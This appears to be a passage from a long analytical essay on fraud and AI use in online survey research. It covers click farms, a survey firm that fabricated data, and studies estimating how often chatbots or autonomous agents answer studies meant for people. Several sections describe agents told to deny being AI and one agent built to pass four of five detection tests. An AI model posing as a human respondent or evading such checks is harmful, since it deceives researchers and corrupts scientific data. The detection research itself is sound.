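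Litman's group continued this work until 2023 and published it in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026). They ran four studies over five years on MTurk, the marketplace Lucid and other platforms, and attributed most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States. The problem respondents used Indian-English names for everyday objects and made typically human errors. For example, they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest when the researchers mentioned a low number first.

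When Moss conducted the first video interview, he saw several men at computers in a dimly lit room, none of whom spoke enough English to hold a conversation. He excluded that participant and started another interview the next day, and the same men appeared. Others were less organised, such as a family whose members shared one account and saw nothing wrong with it. The team also found people in the US renting their accounts to people abroad, and a man who sold a course on taking surveys. CloudResearch vetted about 165,000 MTurk participants and found that 65,000, or 39%, gave junk data.

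CloudResearch sells protection against this problem, so it has an interest in the size of the problem. Its findings don't justify suspecting every worker in India. O'Brochta and Parikh, in *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, surveyed Indian workers on the platform and found that only 3% claimed to be in the United States and that 26% could pass the questions meant to expose foreign workers.

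Many of these respondents say yes to almost anything, including questions about impossible things, so they bias the results as well as adding random noise. A yes often qualifies a person for more surveys, and it is a safe guess for someone who can't read the question well. Suppose nobody in a survey of 1,000 people has ever drunk bleach, but 40 of them say yes to everything. The survey will put the share who have at 4%. If it also asks about another behaviour that nobody engages in, the same 40 will say yes, and the two behaviours will appear perfectly correlated.

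Careless respondents seem to have distorted a survey in 2020. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 4% of American adults had drunk or gargled bleach or other household cleaners to avoid COVID-19. When CloudResearch repeated the survey with quality checks, only people who failed the checks reported doing this, and none of them could give a believable account of it.

### Fraud inside the panel company

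In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight people over faked market-research surveys, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* announced. The fakes came from inside two survey companies, Op4G and Slice MR. According to the facts one defendant accepted in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025), senior staff at Op4G decided around 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. They paid employees, friends and relatives to take the same survey repeatedly while posing as different people. They called these people "ants" and coached them on how to answer the eligibility questions. Sometimes they mixed the false answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs".

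The two companies billed clients more than $10 million for work that included such data, which helped generate about 90% of their revenue in later years. At least four of the eight defendants have pleaded guilty. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* reports at least 64 alleged victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities.

Some of the data ended up in scientific studies. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes a retracted 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers could not establish that their data were false, but they no longer trusted their conclusions. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a federally funded project on measuring mindfulness. An FBI agent told him there was no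 way to know how much of his data was fake, so he threw it all out and collected new data. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings held up.

This case supports the view that people are the bigger problem, but it also weakens two arguments for staying calm about AI. Op4G and Slice kept their own panels, and Rothschild and colleagues rely on panel operators to notice suspicious accounts. That protection depends on the operator's honesty. The case does not involve Prolific, but it is a good reason to have outsiders test any company's assurances.

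Gordon also argued in Research Live that no peer-reviewed research had documented agents infiltrating real surveys on a large scale. For most of the decade after 2014, someone could have said much the same about companies inventing their own respondents. Clients were already discarding surveys finished too quickly or taken repeatedly from one internet address, but it took a whistleblower, an executive who had joined Op4G in 2022, to expose the scheme.

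### Will agents stay rare?

Gordon and colleagues measured the share of respondents who were AI agents only once, early in 2026, so their result can't show whether that share is growing. If it were 0.5% and doubled every three months, it would reach 8% in a year. There is no evidence of growth that fast, but a low starting share doesn't rule it out.

The people who argue that AI agents are rare do not claim that this will last. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he used to feel fairly confident predicting the next year in online sampling, but now wouldn't feel that confident about the next couple of months. He has also written that agents will become cheaper and harder to detect. Litman says that AI is not yet the threat some publications make it out to be, but that "within a short time it very well could be", and he wants researchers to start building defences now.

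Human fraud also suggests that cheats adapt. In 2018, most of the people behind server farms failed cultural questions such as naming an eggplant. About two years later, Ryan (2020), in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, put an eggplant question to 28 suspicious respondents. All 28 got it right, though his version was easier because it offered four names to choose from. More recently, Moss, in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, reports that people working in click farms have started using ChatGPT to answer open-ended questions, which used to be among the best ways to catch them.

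So fraudulent people and AI are not rival explanations. The people who already rent accounts and trade tips are the most likely to use a survey-taking agent, and a rented account would give the agent the history that Rothschild and colleagues say it lacks. Renting many accounts would be much harder on a direct panel that rechecks identities than it was on MTurk, but the identity check would then be the obstacle, and the account history would add little protection.

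Gordon's economic argument, that survey fraud earns too little to be worth the risk, has a similar weakness. Op4G and Slice made a business of survey fraud even though they paid a person for every false survey, and an agent would remove most of that cost. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered experiment with about 4,000 planned participants, should provide better evidence on incentives because it randomly varies base pay and three other factors.

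MTurk, the platform with nearly all of the detections, has closed. Whoever was running bots there may give up or move to another platform. Gordon and colleagues collected their data before the closure, so repeating their study would be the simplest way to find out which happened.

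## The case that some AI help is not contamination

Westwood and his critics disagree about how many answers come from AI, but both sides treat those answers as defects in the data. Lin questions that assumption in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, asking when AI help stops being contamination and becomes part of the "ecological baseline", the ordinary conditions under which people think and answer. To answer that, Lin says, researchers must specify the "target cognitive system" in each study.

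The target cognitive system is whatever is supposed to do the thinking that a study measures, which may be a person alone or a person with the tools they normally use. Using a calculator invalidates a test of mental arithmetic, but a study of how shopkeepers do their accounts is invalid if it takes their calculators away. Rilla and colleagues end their paper on LLM pollution with much the same question about which system a study is meant to measure. Neither they nor Lin thinks researchers should stop guarding against hidden AI use.

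The practical argument is that AI users are now a large part of the population. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 Prolific participants, and 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. The team also examined the chat histories of a separate group and found that heavier users were more likely to use ChatGPT on a study. A researcher who discards AI-assisted submissions therefore loses heavy AI users at a higher rate than other people.

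This matters more when AI help is common. Suppose 600 of 1,000 participants use a chatbot every week, and 100 of those 600 used one in the study. Dropping those 100 reduces the share of weekly users from 60% to 56%. If only ten had used one, the share would hardly change. The argument applies only to dropping participants. If the researcher instead asks everyone to answer without AI and they comply, her sample stays the same.

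The case also has a philosophical version, based on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that a mind can extend beyond the head. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) draws on this work in discussing AI. But Otto wrote the notebook himself and had already accepted what was in it. A chatbot's new opinion on flood relief doesn't meet that condition, so the argument gives little support to someone who submits that opinion as their own.

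Lin also sorts studies by risk. Text-heavy tasks are at the highest risk, cognitive tasks run in a browser are becoming vulnerable, and studies that supervise participants or vet their identity are at lower risk. This ranking describes how exposed a study is to AI help, not whether the help does harm. A study of how people write complaint letters is in the highest risk group, but if the researcher wants to know how people write them today, letters drafted with a chatbot are part of what she is studying.

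### Four kinds of help

Suppose the psychologist with the flood experiment runs three more studies. In an attitude study, she asks who should pay for flood relief and why. In a memory study, participants read a news story and later write down what they remember. In a study of everyday decisions, she asks participants to choose flood insurance as they would at home. The table shows whether an answer given with AI help still measures what she intends.

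| The participant uses AI to | Attitude study | Memory study | Everyday decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a question | Yes, if the translation is accurate | Yes, unless it shows them the story again | Yes, if they would translate it at home |
| Polish grammar | The position, usually; its strength and tone, less reliably | The facts recalled, but not the wording | Yes |
| Get an opinion | No | No | Yes, if they would ask at home |
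| Look up a fact | Usually, unless the attitude depends on what they already know | No | Yes, if they would look it up at home |

Translation is the easiest kind of AI help to defend, because survey researchers use AI to translate too, though Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues want humans to check the output. When a participant translates privately, nobody checks the translation, and two Spanish speakers may answer slightly different questions. That could matter for an attitude scale, where "should" and "must" may get different answers. But banning translation would exclude people with weak English, whose views the study may need.

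Translation can also hide that a participant is ineligible. The participants abroad whom Litman described to the Association for Psychological Science would have been harder to spot if their translations had been accurate, but they would still have been ineligible.

Using AI to polish wording seems almost as harmless, and it is common. The blog post *AI in Surveys* reports that in a study of about 800 Prolific users, the most common reason for using AI was help expressing their thoughts. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,201 Prolific participants in Germany about their use of AI on the platform. 73% reported none, 6% reported using it to generate or choose answers, and the rest reported minor language revisions.

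Language models often do more than polish, though. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the essays considerably and in a common direction. One correction reversed the student's position. The student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and "perhaps" was gone. The team measured the overall shift with embeddings, which represent text as numbers and can pick up style as well as meaning, so the size of the shift doesn't show how often students' positions changed.

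In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues, then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. The writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better than their own text did. Other people, who did not know AI was involved, thought the writers of the AI versions were more extreme, more confident and much more likely to be native English speakers. These differences shrank but did not disappear when the model had only rewritten or improved a complete paragraph.

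For the attitude study, this means a polished answer will usually show which side someone is on but may exaggerate how strongly they feel. The psychologist can probably accept that if she only wants to count how many people think the government should pay, but she can't if she wants to measure anger, because the AI versions also seemed less angry. The blog post *Who Answered This Survey?* argues that a few genuine words, even incoherent ones, are worth more than an inauthentic answer.

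When a participant asks a model for an opinion and submits it, an attitude study measures the model's output, or at best the participant's willingness to go along with it. This form of help is not rare. Sehgal and colleagues found that 55% of AI-assisted submissions included AI content for a subjective or personal question, such as one about an attitude or preference.

AI help is harder to judge when the participant sincerely adopts the advice. People ask chatbots what to buy, and a study of everyday decisions should include that. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a useful design. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's judgement, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% where it agreed. Because the researchers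 recorded both answers, they could study the unaided judgement as well as the assisted one, whereas an ordinary survey would record only the assisted one.

Looking up answers defeats the purpose of a memory test or knowledge quiz. It can also distort comparisons. Aung points out that a population could seem to learn more about health over time when it had only started using chatbots. Differences between age or income groups could also reflect who has the tools. But if researchers want to know whether people would get the right treatment in practice, being able to look it up is useful, and a test that forbids this may underestimate how well they would do.

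Researchers can study people both with and without AI help. *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, a registered trial, randomly assigns people to do the same cognitive tasks with or without a language model. The testing platform limits how often the group without AI can switch screens. The trial studies the person alone in one group and the person using the model in the other, and its result is the comparison between the two.

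Using a chatbot to look things up may distort people's stated opinions less than their knowledge scores. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access. Among those who had it write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people without access. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

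Sehgal and colleagues turned this kind of distinction into a coding rule. They counted a submission as AI-assisted if ChatGPT supplied or materially added something the researchers wanted from the participant, but not if it only edited or translated an answer whose substance the participant had already provided. They had a language model apply the rule, and its decisions on 100 submissions agreed fairly well with a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The rule is workable, but it requires the chat history, which researchers almost never have.

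### Editing a paper and inventing a result

The same test applies to authors. Readers of a scientific paper want to know what the researchers did and found, and how well the English is written is not part of the evidence. Aung warns about AI-assisted survey answers, and declares in the same article that AI helped only with language editing and readability. These positions are consistent because a survey participant's text is the data, while a paper's text describes data that exist separately, and the author can check each sentence against them.

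If a model invents the data, there are no real observations to check the results against. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* calls generating fake content and presenting it as science academic fraud, but accepts that researchers can give menial tasks to AI. Disclosing that a model helped with the writing would not make an invented result acceptable.

Language editing still carries a risk for honest authors. A model that deletes "perhaps" from a student essay can also delete it from a paper's discussion section, which makes a tentative finding sound firm. Authors should catch this because they know what they found, but the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. Researchers may read more carefully than people paid to write about politics, because their reputations are at stake.

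### Help that changes the thought

A more serious objection is that AI help may change what people think as well as how they phrase it. In 2023, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some had a writing assistant that argued for one side, and it affected both the opinions they expressed and their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*.

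In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas. Topics from the suggestions then turned up in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control. All three projects used deliberately slanted assistants, so they don't show how far an ordinary chatbot would move someone. They do undermine the idea that a person who approves every sentence must already have had the thought.

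A defender of AI help could reply that newspapers and friends change people's minds too. If people's views have shifted over a year of talking to chatbots, a survey should record the new views, because the population has changed. But if respondents' views shift while they are filling in the survey, the sample no longer represents the rest of the population, who did not go through that shift. The same problem arises in a study of everyday decisions if participants consult AI only because the study is tedious.

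### What participants agreed to

People who accept money to give their own answers have agreed to do so, whatever they do at home. A participant who uses AI when the instructions prohibit it has broken that agreement, even if the answer is accurate. Honest participants are also worse off, since they spend more time for the same pay. However, researchers rarely enforce the rule. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions where AI was clearly prohibited and a payment decision was recorded, and participants were paid for all of them.

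The agreement is less clear when the instructions don't mention AI. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* notes that participants often don't realise that AI help undermines the data. *AI in Surveys* reports that others avoid using AI because they think it would be cheating. A researcher who wants unaided answers has to say so, but could still allow AI translation for participants who need it.

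### What disclosure would and would not repair

Rilla and colleagues warn that the distortions from AI help are impossible to disentangle afterwards. If 80 of the psychologist's 800 explanations are AI-assisted and she doesn't know which, she can't compare them with the others or test whether her result depends on them. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to treat AI as part of normal thinking, because a study of people with their tools has to record which tools they used. Tchernichovski and Jacoby therefore distinguish undisclosed agents in a survey of human judgement from systems designed to combine people with disclosed agents.

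Disclosure would let the psychologist analyse the 80 answers separately, keep the translated ones and drop those whose opinions came from the AI, but it wouldn't give her the answers those people would have written alone. To get those, she would have to ask for a rough answer first and allow help afterwards. Participants also can't disclose an influence they didn't notice. Warnings may not help much either. When Röttger and colleagues told writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, the writers didn't edit the AI's text more often or become less likely to prefer it.

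Some people will also forget or deny that they used AI. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific participants, 11% said they had ever used it on a study there. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users whose histories the team could read, 68% had used it on a Prolific study. The groups are not directly comparable, since the second consisted of established ChatGPT users, but the gap is large enough to make self-reports doubtful.

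Romberg and colleagues propose a "hybrid panel" in which people and language models answer surveys together over several years, with the AI's role open from the start. A model might suggest answers for participants to check, or predict their answers to questions they were not asked, and later rounds would test those predictions against what the participants say. In their pilot, 83% of participants said they would probably join an ordinary panel and 69% a hybrid one. Those willing to join the hybrid panel liked AI more, leaned further to the right and were more often men. A panel meant to reflect how people now live with AI could therefore underrepresent people who want to avoid it.

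## How often AI answers studies meant for people

Published estimates of how many participants use AI range from none to more than 80%. Xu and Malkin (2026) reported both results in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. None of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid AI seemed to have used it. They ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk without that request, and 83.7% of the 49 participants seemed to have used AI.

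The estimates vary mostly because researchers count different things, set different tasks, recruit participants in different places and look for different signs of AI.

### What the estimates count

Some researchers count the people who have ever used AI to answer a study, and others count those who used it in one study. The share who have ever done it is bound to be larger, and it can only grow as the same people take more studies.

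The rate also depends on whether researchers count submissions or single answers. Suppose 30 of the 800 participants in the flood study have a chatbot write their explanation but choose the donation themselves. AI-generated text then appears in 3.8% of the submissions but only 1.9% of the 1,600 answers.

How often participants use AI depends heavily on the task. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the MTurk workers they asked to summarise scientific text used a language model, and people often use ChatGPT for this kind of task. By contrast, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a survey in which Prolific participants could add comments if they wished, so they had little reason to get a chatbot to write them. A text classifier labelled all 456 comments as human-written.

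Platforms differ both in how much AI their members use and in how many participants may be connected to each other. In Xu and Malkin's MTurk sample, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, while nobody in the Prolific sample did. Some of the 83.7% may therefore have been one group of people working together.

Each kind of evidence about AI use has limits. Self-reports depend on memory, honesty and wording. About a third of Prolific users surveyed by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and A. J. Alvero said they had used AI to answer questions, according to Zulkey (2024). Two years later, only 11% told Sehgal and colleagues that they had ever used it to help complete a study on Prolific. Typing data can show that someone pasted an answer, but usually not where it came from. Using such data, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research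 in the Behavioral Sciences* that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants had used AI or outsourced their answers in some other way. Chat histories show the request to the chatbot and its reply, but researchers can rarely get them.

| Study | What it counts | Platform | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | People who ever used AI on a study | Prolific | Self-report | 11.3% |
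| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever used it on a study | Prolific | Chat histories | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions by those weekly users | Prolific | Chat histories | 1.00% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in Zulkey | People who ever used AI to answer questions | Prolific | Self-report | About a third |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | People in a summarising task | MTurk | Text classifier, typing data | 33–46% |
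| Rilla and colleagues | People who tried to copy or paste on one page | Prolific | Copy and paste log | 45% |
| Asher and colleagues | People in three studies | Prolific | Typing data | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | People in one survey | Prolific | Pasting, self-report | 8%, or 0% when asked to avoid AI |
| Xu and Malkin | People in one survey | MTurk | Pasting, self-report | 83.7% |
| *Generative Gap Filling* | Optional comments | Prolific | Text classifier | 0% |
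| Westwood and Frederick | AI assistance in one audit | One platform | Typing speed, pasting | 4.4% |
| Gordon and colleagues | AI agents among respondents | MTurk | Check for software control | 11–16% |
| Gordon and colleagues | AI agents among respondents | All other platforms tested | Check for software control | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five AI tests | Seven platforms | Tests inside the survey | 6.0–41.0% |

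Averaging these numbers would be meaningless. Only the 1.00% is close to a direct estimate of p, the share of submissions that a model wrote or materially shaped, and it covers one chatbot on one platform.

### The 45% who copied or pasted

The 45% in the table is the share of participants who tried to copy or paste at least once on a page with an open-ended question, not the share who used AI. Rilla and colleagues, who recorded these attempts, describe them as "suggesting potential cases" of AI use.

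Some of those cases were surely real, since many answers looked machine-written and one contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also copy a word to look it up, or draft an answer elsewhere and paste it in. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of their submissions and decided that one alone was not enough to suspect anyone.

AI use in the pilot could also have been higher than 45%, because the log would not have recorded a participant who read an answer off a phone and retyped it. The earlier version of the paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), says the pilot is meant to illustrate the problem, not to report new empirical findings, and other researchers should use it only as an illustration.

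### Testing the tests on 211 people

A team led by Grace Zhang at the University of Chicago published a much more careful estimate in PNAS on October 15, 2026. Before counting, the team found out which tests could distinguish people from AI agents.

Their survey contained 12 tests. Several were types Westwood had used, such as attention checks, reverse shibboleths, a question about AI use, and questions that required processing sound or pictures. Others were hidden instructions. The rest recorded how the respondent typed, how they moved a slider, and Google reCAPTCHA v3's estimate of how likely the visit was to be automated.

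The researchers gave this survey to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They also gave it to three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus), with short instructions that included not admitting to being AI.

Seven of the tests were useless, either because almost no human or agent failed them or because more than 16% of humans did. A researcher who used a test that many humans fail, without first trying it on people in person, could easily have reported widespread AI use among people who just found a question hard.

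The five tests Zhang and colleagues kept were the typing measure, a multipart reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA. On each test, fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the commercial agents failed. They then flagged any respondent who failed at least one test, which caught all the commercial agents that worked alone and five of the 211 people (2.4%).

On the online platforms, the failure rates were:

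- Prolific: 6.0% of 200 respondents
- Verasight: 8.6% of 105
- CloudResearch Connect: 10.8% of 205
- Cint's Theorem: 11.8% of 76
- Clickworker: 14.3% of 105
- Qualtrics's panel: 19.6% of 102
- MTurk, reached through CloudResearch: 41.0% of 100

Prolific was the only platform whose rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. The samples are small, so the order of the platforms in the middle could easily change if the study were repeated.

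### Correcting for false positives

Some of the flagged respondents must be genuine, because some genuine people failed in person. If the tests catch every agent, the percentage of respondents who are agents, p, is:

p = 100 × (flagged − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4)

For Prolific, this is 3.6 divided by 97.6, or about 3.7%. For MTurk, it is 38.6 divided by 97.6, or about 39.5%. At those rates, a sample of 800, like the psychologist's, would include about 30 suspect submissions if it came from Prolific and about 316 if it came from MTurk.

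The Prolific figure is quite uncertain. It rests on 12 flagged people in a sample of 200, so the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. The corrected share would then be between about 1% and 8%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 2.4%, which comes from only five people.

Another result suggests that agents are scarce on Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2026 benchmark in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. If every person passed and agents on Prolific failed 83% of the time, as in the benchmark, the 2% failure rate would mean that about 2.4% of respondents were agents. Some people must have failed too, so the real share was probably lower, unless agents on Prolific pass such checks more often than those in the benchmark.

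Neither calculation removes people who break the rules. The 211 people took the survey in front of research assistants, who would have noticed anyone consulting a phone, so 2.4% is the failure rate for people who followed the rules. At home, people can look up answers and paste text, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could make them fail. The failure rate for unsupervised people is probably higher, and subtracting only 2.4 percentage points leaves some of those who failed in the count.

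On MTurk, the typing measure alone flagged 37.0% of respondents, and the other four tests together raised the total by only four percentage points. Both AI agents and people who paste answers from ChatGPT can fail the typing measure. Gordon and colleagues found software controlling the browser in only 11–16% of MTurk submissions, so people who pasted could account for much of the difference between the two results.

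On Prolific, the typing measure flagged only 1.5% of respondents. More than half of the flags on Prolific came from respondents who passed the typing measure and the reverse shibboleth but then followed a hidden instruction. Following a hidden instruction seems to be better evidence that software read the page, but a person who copies a whole question into a chatbot may copy the invisible text too. That person's answer is AI-assisted and counts toward p, but the person isn't an agent.

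The tests did not flag people at random. When Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged respondents, the average rating among MTurk respondents of how ethical it is to use AI on surveys fell from 2.33 to 1.22, and it no longer differed significantly from the average among people tested in person. This result fits equally well whether the flagged respondents were AI agents or people using chatbots.

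### The agent that knew the tests

The correction assumes that the tests detect every agent, and Zhang and colleagues checked this assumption. They had independent experts build six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests detected all six every time. When a person helped commercial agents, the tests still detected Manus in 96.7% of runs but detected Atlas in only 66.7%, possibly in part because of a flaw in the survey's design.

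If the tests caught only 66.7% of the agents on the platforms, the corrected shares would rise to about 5.6% on Prolific and 60% on MTurk. This is unlikely, because it assumes that everyone who cheats sits beside their agent and helps. But this kind of cheating would be the hardest to tell from ordinary participation, because it involves a real person with a real account.

Another expert had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey while building an agent. The four tests other than reCAPTCHA never caught the finished agent. Its designer did not try to evade reCAPTCHA, because that would have violated browsers' terms and conditions. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

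An AI agent that loses $5.23 per survey can't earn its operator a living, so Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that many such agents went undetected in their samples. They also checked how the platforms with low failure rates enrol people, and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

Cost is much less of an obstacle for someone who wants to change a result. Westwood's upper estimate for changing the leader in a national poll was 52 false answers, which would cost about $324 at $6.23 each. The attacker would still need the accounts and prior knowledge of the tests, and these requirements are a better defence than the price.

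The price of running an AI agent may also change. In January and February 2026, Rilla and colleagues ran nine agent setups through a different survey, 40 times each. Three used free models on the researchers' own computer and cost nothing beyond electricity, while the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey. These figures exclude setup time and the computer itself, which had a high-end graphics card. Every setup failed at least one check, so none was both cheap and undetectable. Rilla and colleagues conclude that present prevalence is a poor guide to future risk. This seems right, because Zhang and colleagues measured prevalence on the platforms at one point in time, and the costs that kept it low are changing.

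### Checking 712,930 submissions against chat histories

In October 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues reported what people had asked ChatGPT while taking studies. They asked 767 Prolific participants who had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier project to upload their Prolific records as well. Of these, 425 did, and 408 had usable records. All of them had said they used ChatGPT at least once a week.

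The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies, from December 2022 to February 2026. By matching times, the researchers found that in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%, the participant had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting the study and finishing it. A language model then reviewed those exchanges and judged that in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval, 0.72% to 1.32%), ChatGPT had supplied something the participant was supposed to provide.

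The 1.76% is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It includes every submission with visible ChatGPT messages, though many of those conversations plainly weren't about the study, so it is an upper limit on how often people visibly used ChatGPT for the study.

Most of the assistance was also brief. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the participant had a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the messages typically spanned 29% of the time the participant spent on the study. Participants seem to have asked for help with a particular question and done the rest themselves. About half of the assisted submissions (52.6%) involved a bounded answer, such as a rating or a choice, so a researcher who looks for AI use only in free-text answers would miss a lot of it.

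Among submissions that researchers either approved or rejected, they approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted ones and 99.7% of the others. These rates don't prove that researchers missed the AI use, because some may have noticed it and paid anyway.

### How 68% and 1% can both be true

Of the 408 participants, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one Prolific study. This is compatible with the 1% figure because participants had made an average of 1,747 submissions each. If each participant had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using ChatGPT on any given submission, about 83% would have used it at least once.

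A few people accounted for most of the AI use. The top 5%, or 21 people, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions, about 217 each. About 258 others used AI at least once and averaged ten assisted submissions each. The remaining 129 or so had none. Without the top 21, the overall rate would have been 0.40%.

For the psychologist with 800 participants, the 1% figure is the useful one, and it would mean about eight AI-assisted submissions in an average study. Given the 68% figure, she can't divide her participants into honest people and cheats, because most weekly ChatGPT users have probably used it in a study at some point, though some will have done so where the researcher didn't mind.

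Self-reports miss much of this use, and Sehgal and colleagues tested whether embarrassment was the reason. Besides asking people directly, they ran a list experiment with 1,996 others, who saw several statements and reported only how many were true of them, so nobody had to admit to using AI individually. Only some participants' lists included a statement about having used AI on a Prolific study, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share who had. The estimate was 14.2%, which was not significantly higher than the 11.3% who admitted it when asked directly.

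In a follow-up survey, 63.4% of participants reported using ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those people had used it on a study, that would be 43% of all participants, three times what the list experiment found. The 43% is a rough figure because participants who donate their ChatGPT histories may not be typical. Fear of admitting ChatGPT use does not seem to explain the gap, since the list experiment removes most of that fear. Perhaps people forget that they asked ChatGPT about a question in a study, or don't think of it as help.

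### Whom the chat histories leave out

Of the 4,600 people who answered the screening questions for the original project, 2,884 qualified, 767 finished the study and donated their chat histories, and 408 ended up in the analysis. Someone who cheats on every study might well refuse to donate their chats. Sehgal and colleagues found that, among donors, those who uploaded their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not, but they couldn't check the larger group who never donated a history.

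Participants gave their ChatGPT histories months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, and the later invitation did not mention the earlier donation, so they had little reason to make their behaviour look better in advance. But any chats they had already deleted would be missing.

Two other biases work in opposite directions. Every donor was a regular ChatGPT user, which probably raises the rate. If the 37% of Prolific participants who were not regular users never used AI on studies, and took as many studies as the donors did, the platform's rate would be about 0.6%. But 76.5% of the donors also used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the researchers did not see those chats. Even if that use had tripled the number of assisted submissions, the rate would have been only 3%.

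The denominator may matter more, because the 712,930 records include studies that people abandoned or were screened out of, as well as those they completed. Few people would ask ChatGPT for help with a study that rejects them after two questions. The rate among completed submissions, which are the ones that end up in datasets, could therefore be somewhat higher than 1%.

Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in AI assistance over more than three years, which is surprising given how much more people use ChatGPT now. But each participant entered the data only after starting to use ChatGPT, so the result applies to established users. Assistance on Prolific may still have grown if a larger share of participants now use chatbots regularly, and the method could not have detected this. The data also end in February 2026 and do not cover marketplaces.

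An average over 127,000 studies also doesn't show how they differ. Lin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported AI use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that AI assistance can be common in some settings and rare overall. They found that it was more likely in longer and better-paid studies, so researchers who ask for four paragraphs of writing can't assume that the rate in their study is 1%.

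### Westwood and Frederick's audit

Westwood and Frederick's audit, published in PNAS in 2026, covered one platform and identified AI use from typing speed and pasting, according to Zhang and colleagues. Sehgal and colleagues report that Westwood and Frederick estimated AI assistance at 4.4% and projected that this would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. The audit also found that AI detectors disagree markedly with one another.

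The most serious objection that Rothschild and colleagues raised is that the questionnaire is missing. Without it, it is hard to know whether the 4.4% rate came from a question that invites a long essay, which would be reassuring, or from one that needs six words, which would be alarming.

There is less reason to dismiss typing data in general. Zhang and colleagues' typing measure flagged none of the 211 people they tested in person, so a well-designed typing measure can have very few false positives when people follow the rules. However, their measure differed from Westwood and Frederick's and allowed for text that a browser fills in automatically. It also can't tell whether someone pasted text from a chatbot or from Wikipedia.

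The audit's 4.4% is believable. It is close to the corrected 3.7% for Prolific and well within the range of the other estimates for single studies. It is more than four times Sehgal and colleagues' average, but a single survey could easily differ from the average by that much. The figure is weak evidence about online research in general, because it comes from one platform and is little help in estimating how often AI agents, rather than people using chatbots, take part.

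### What would settle the disagreements

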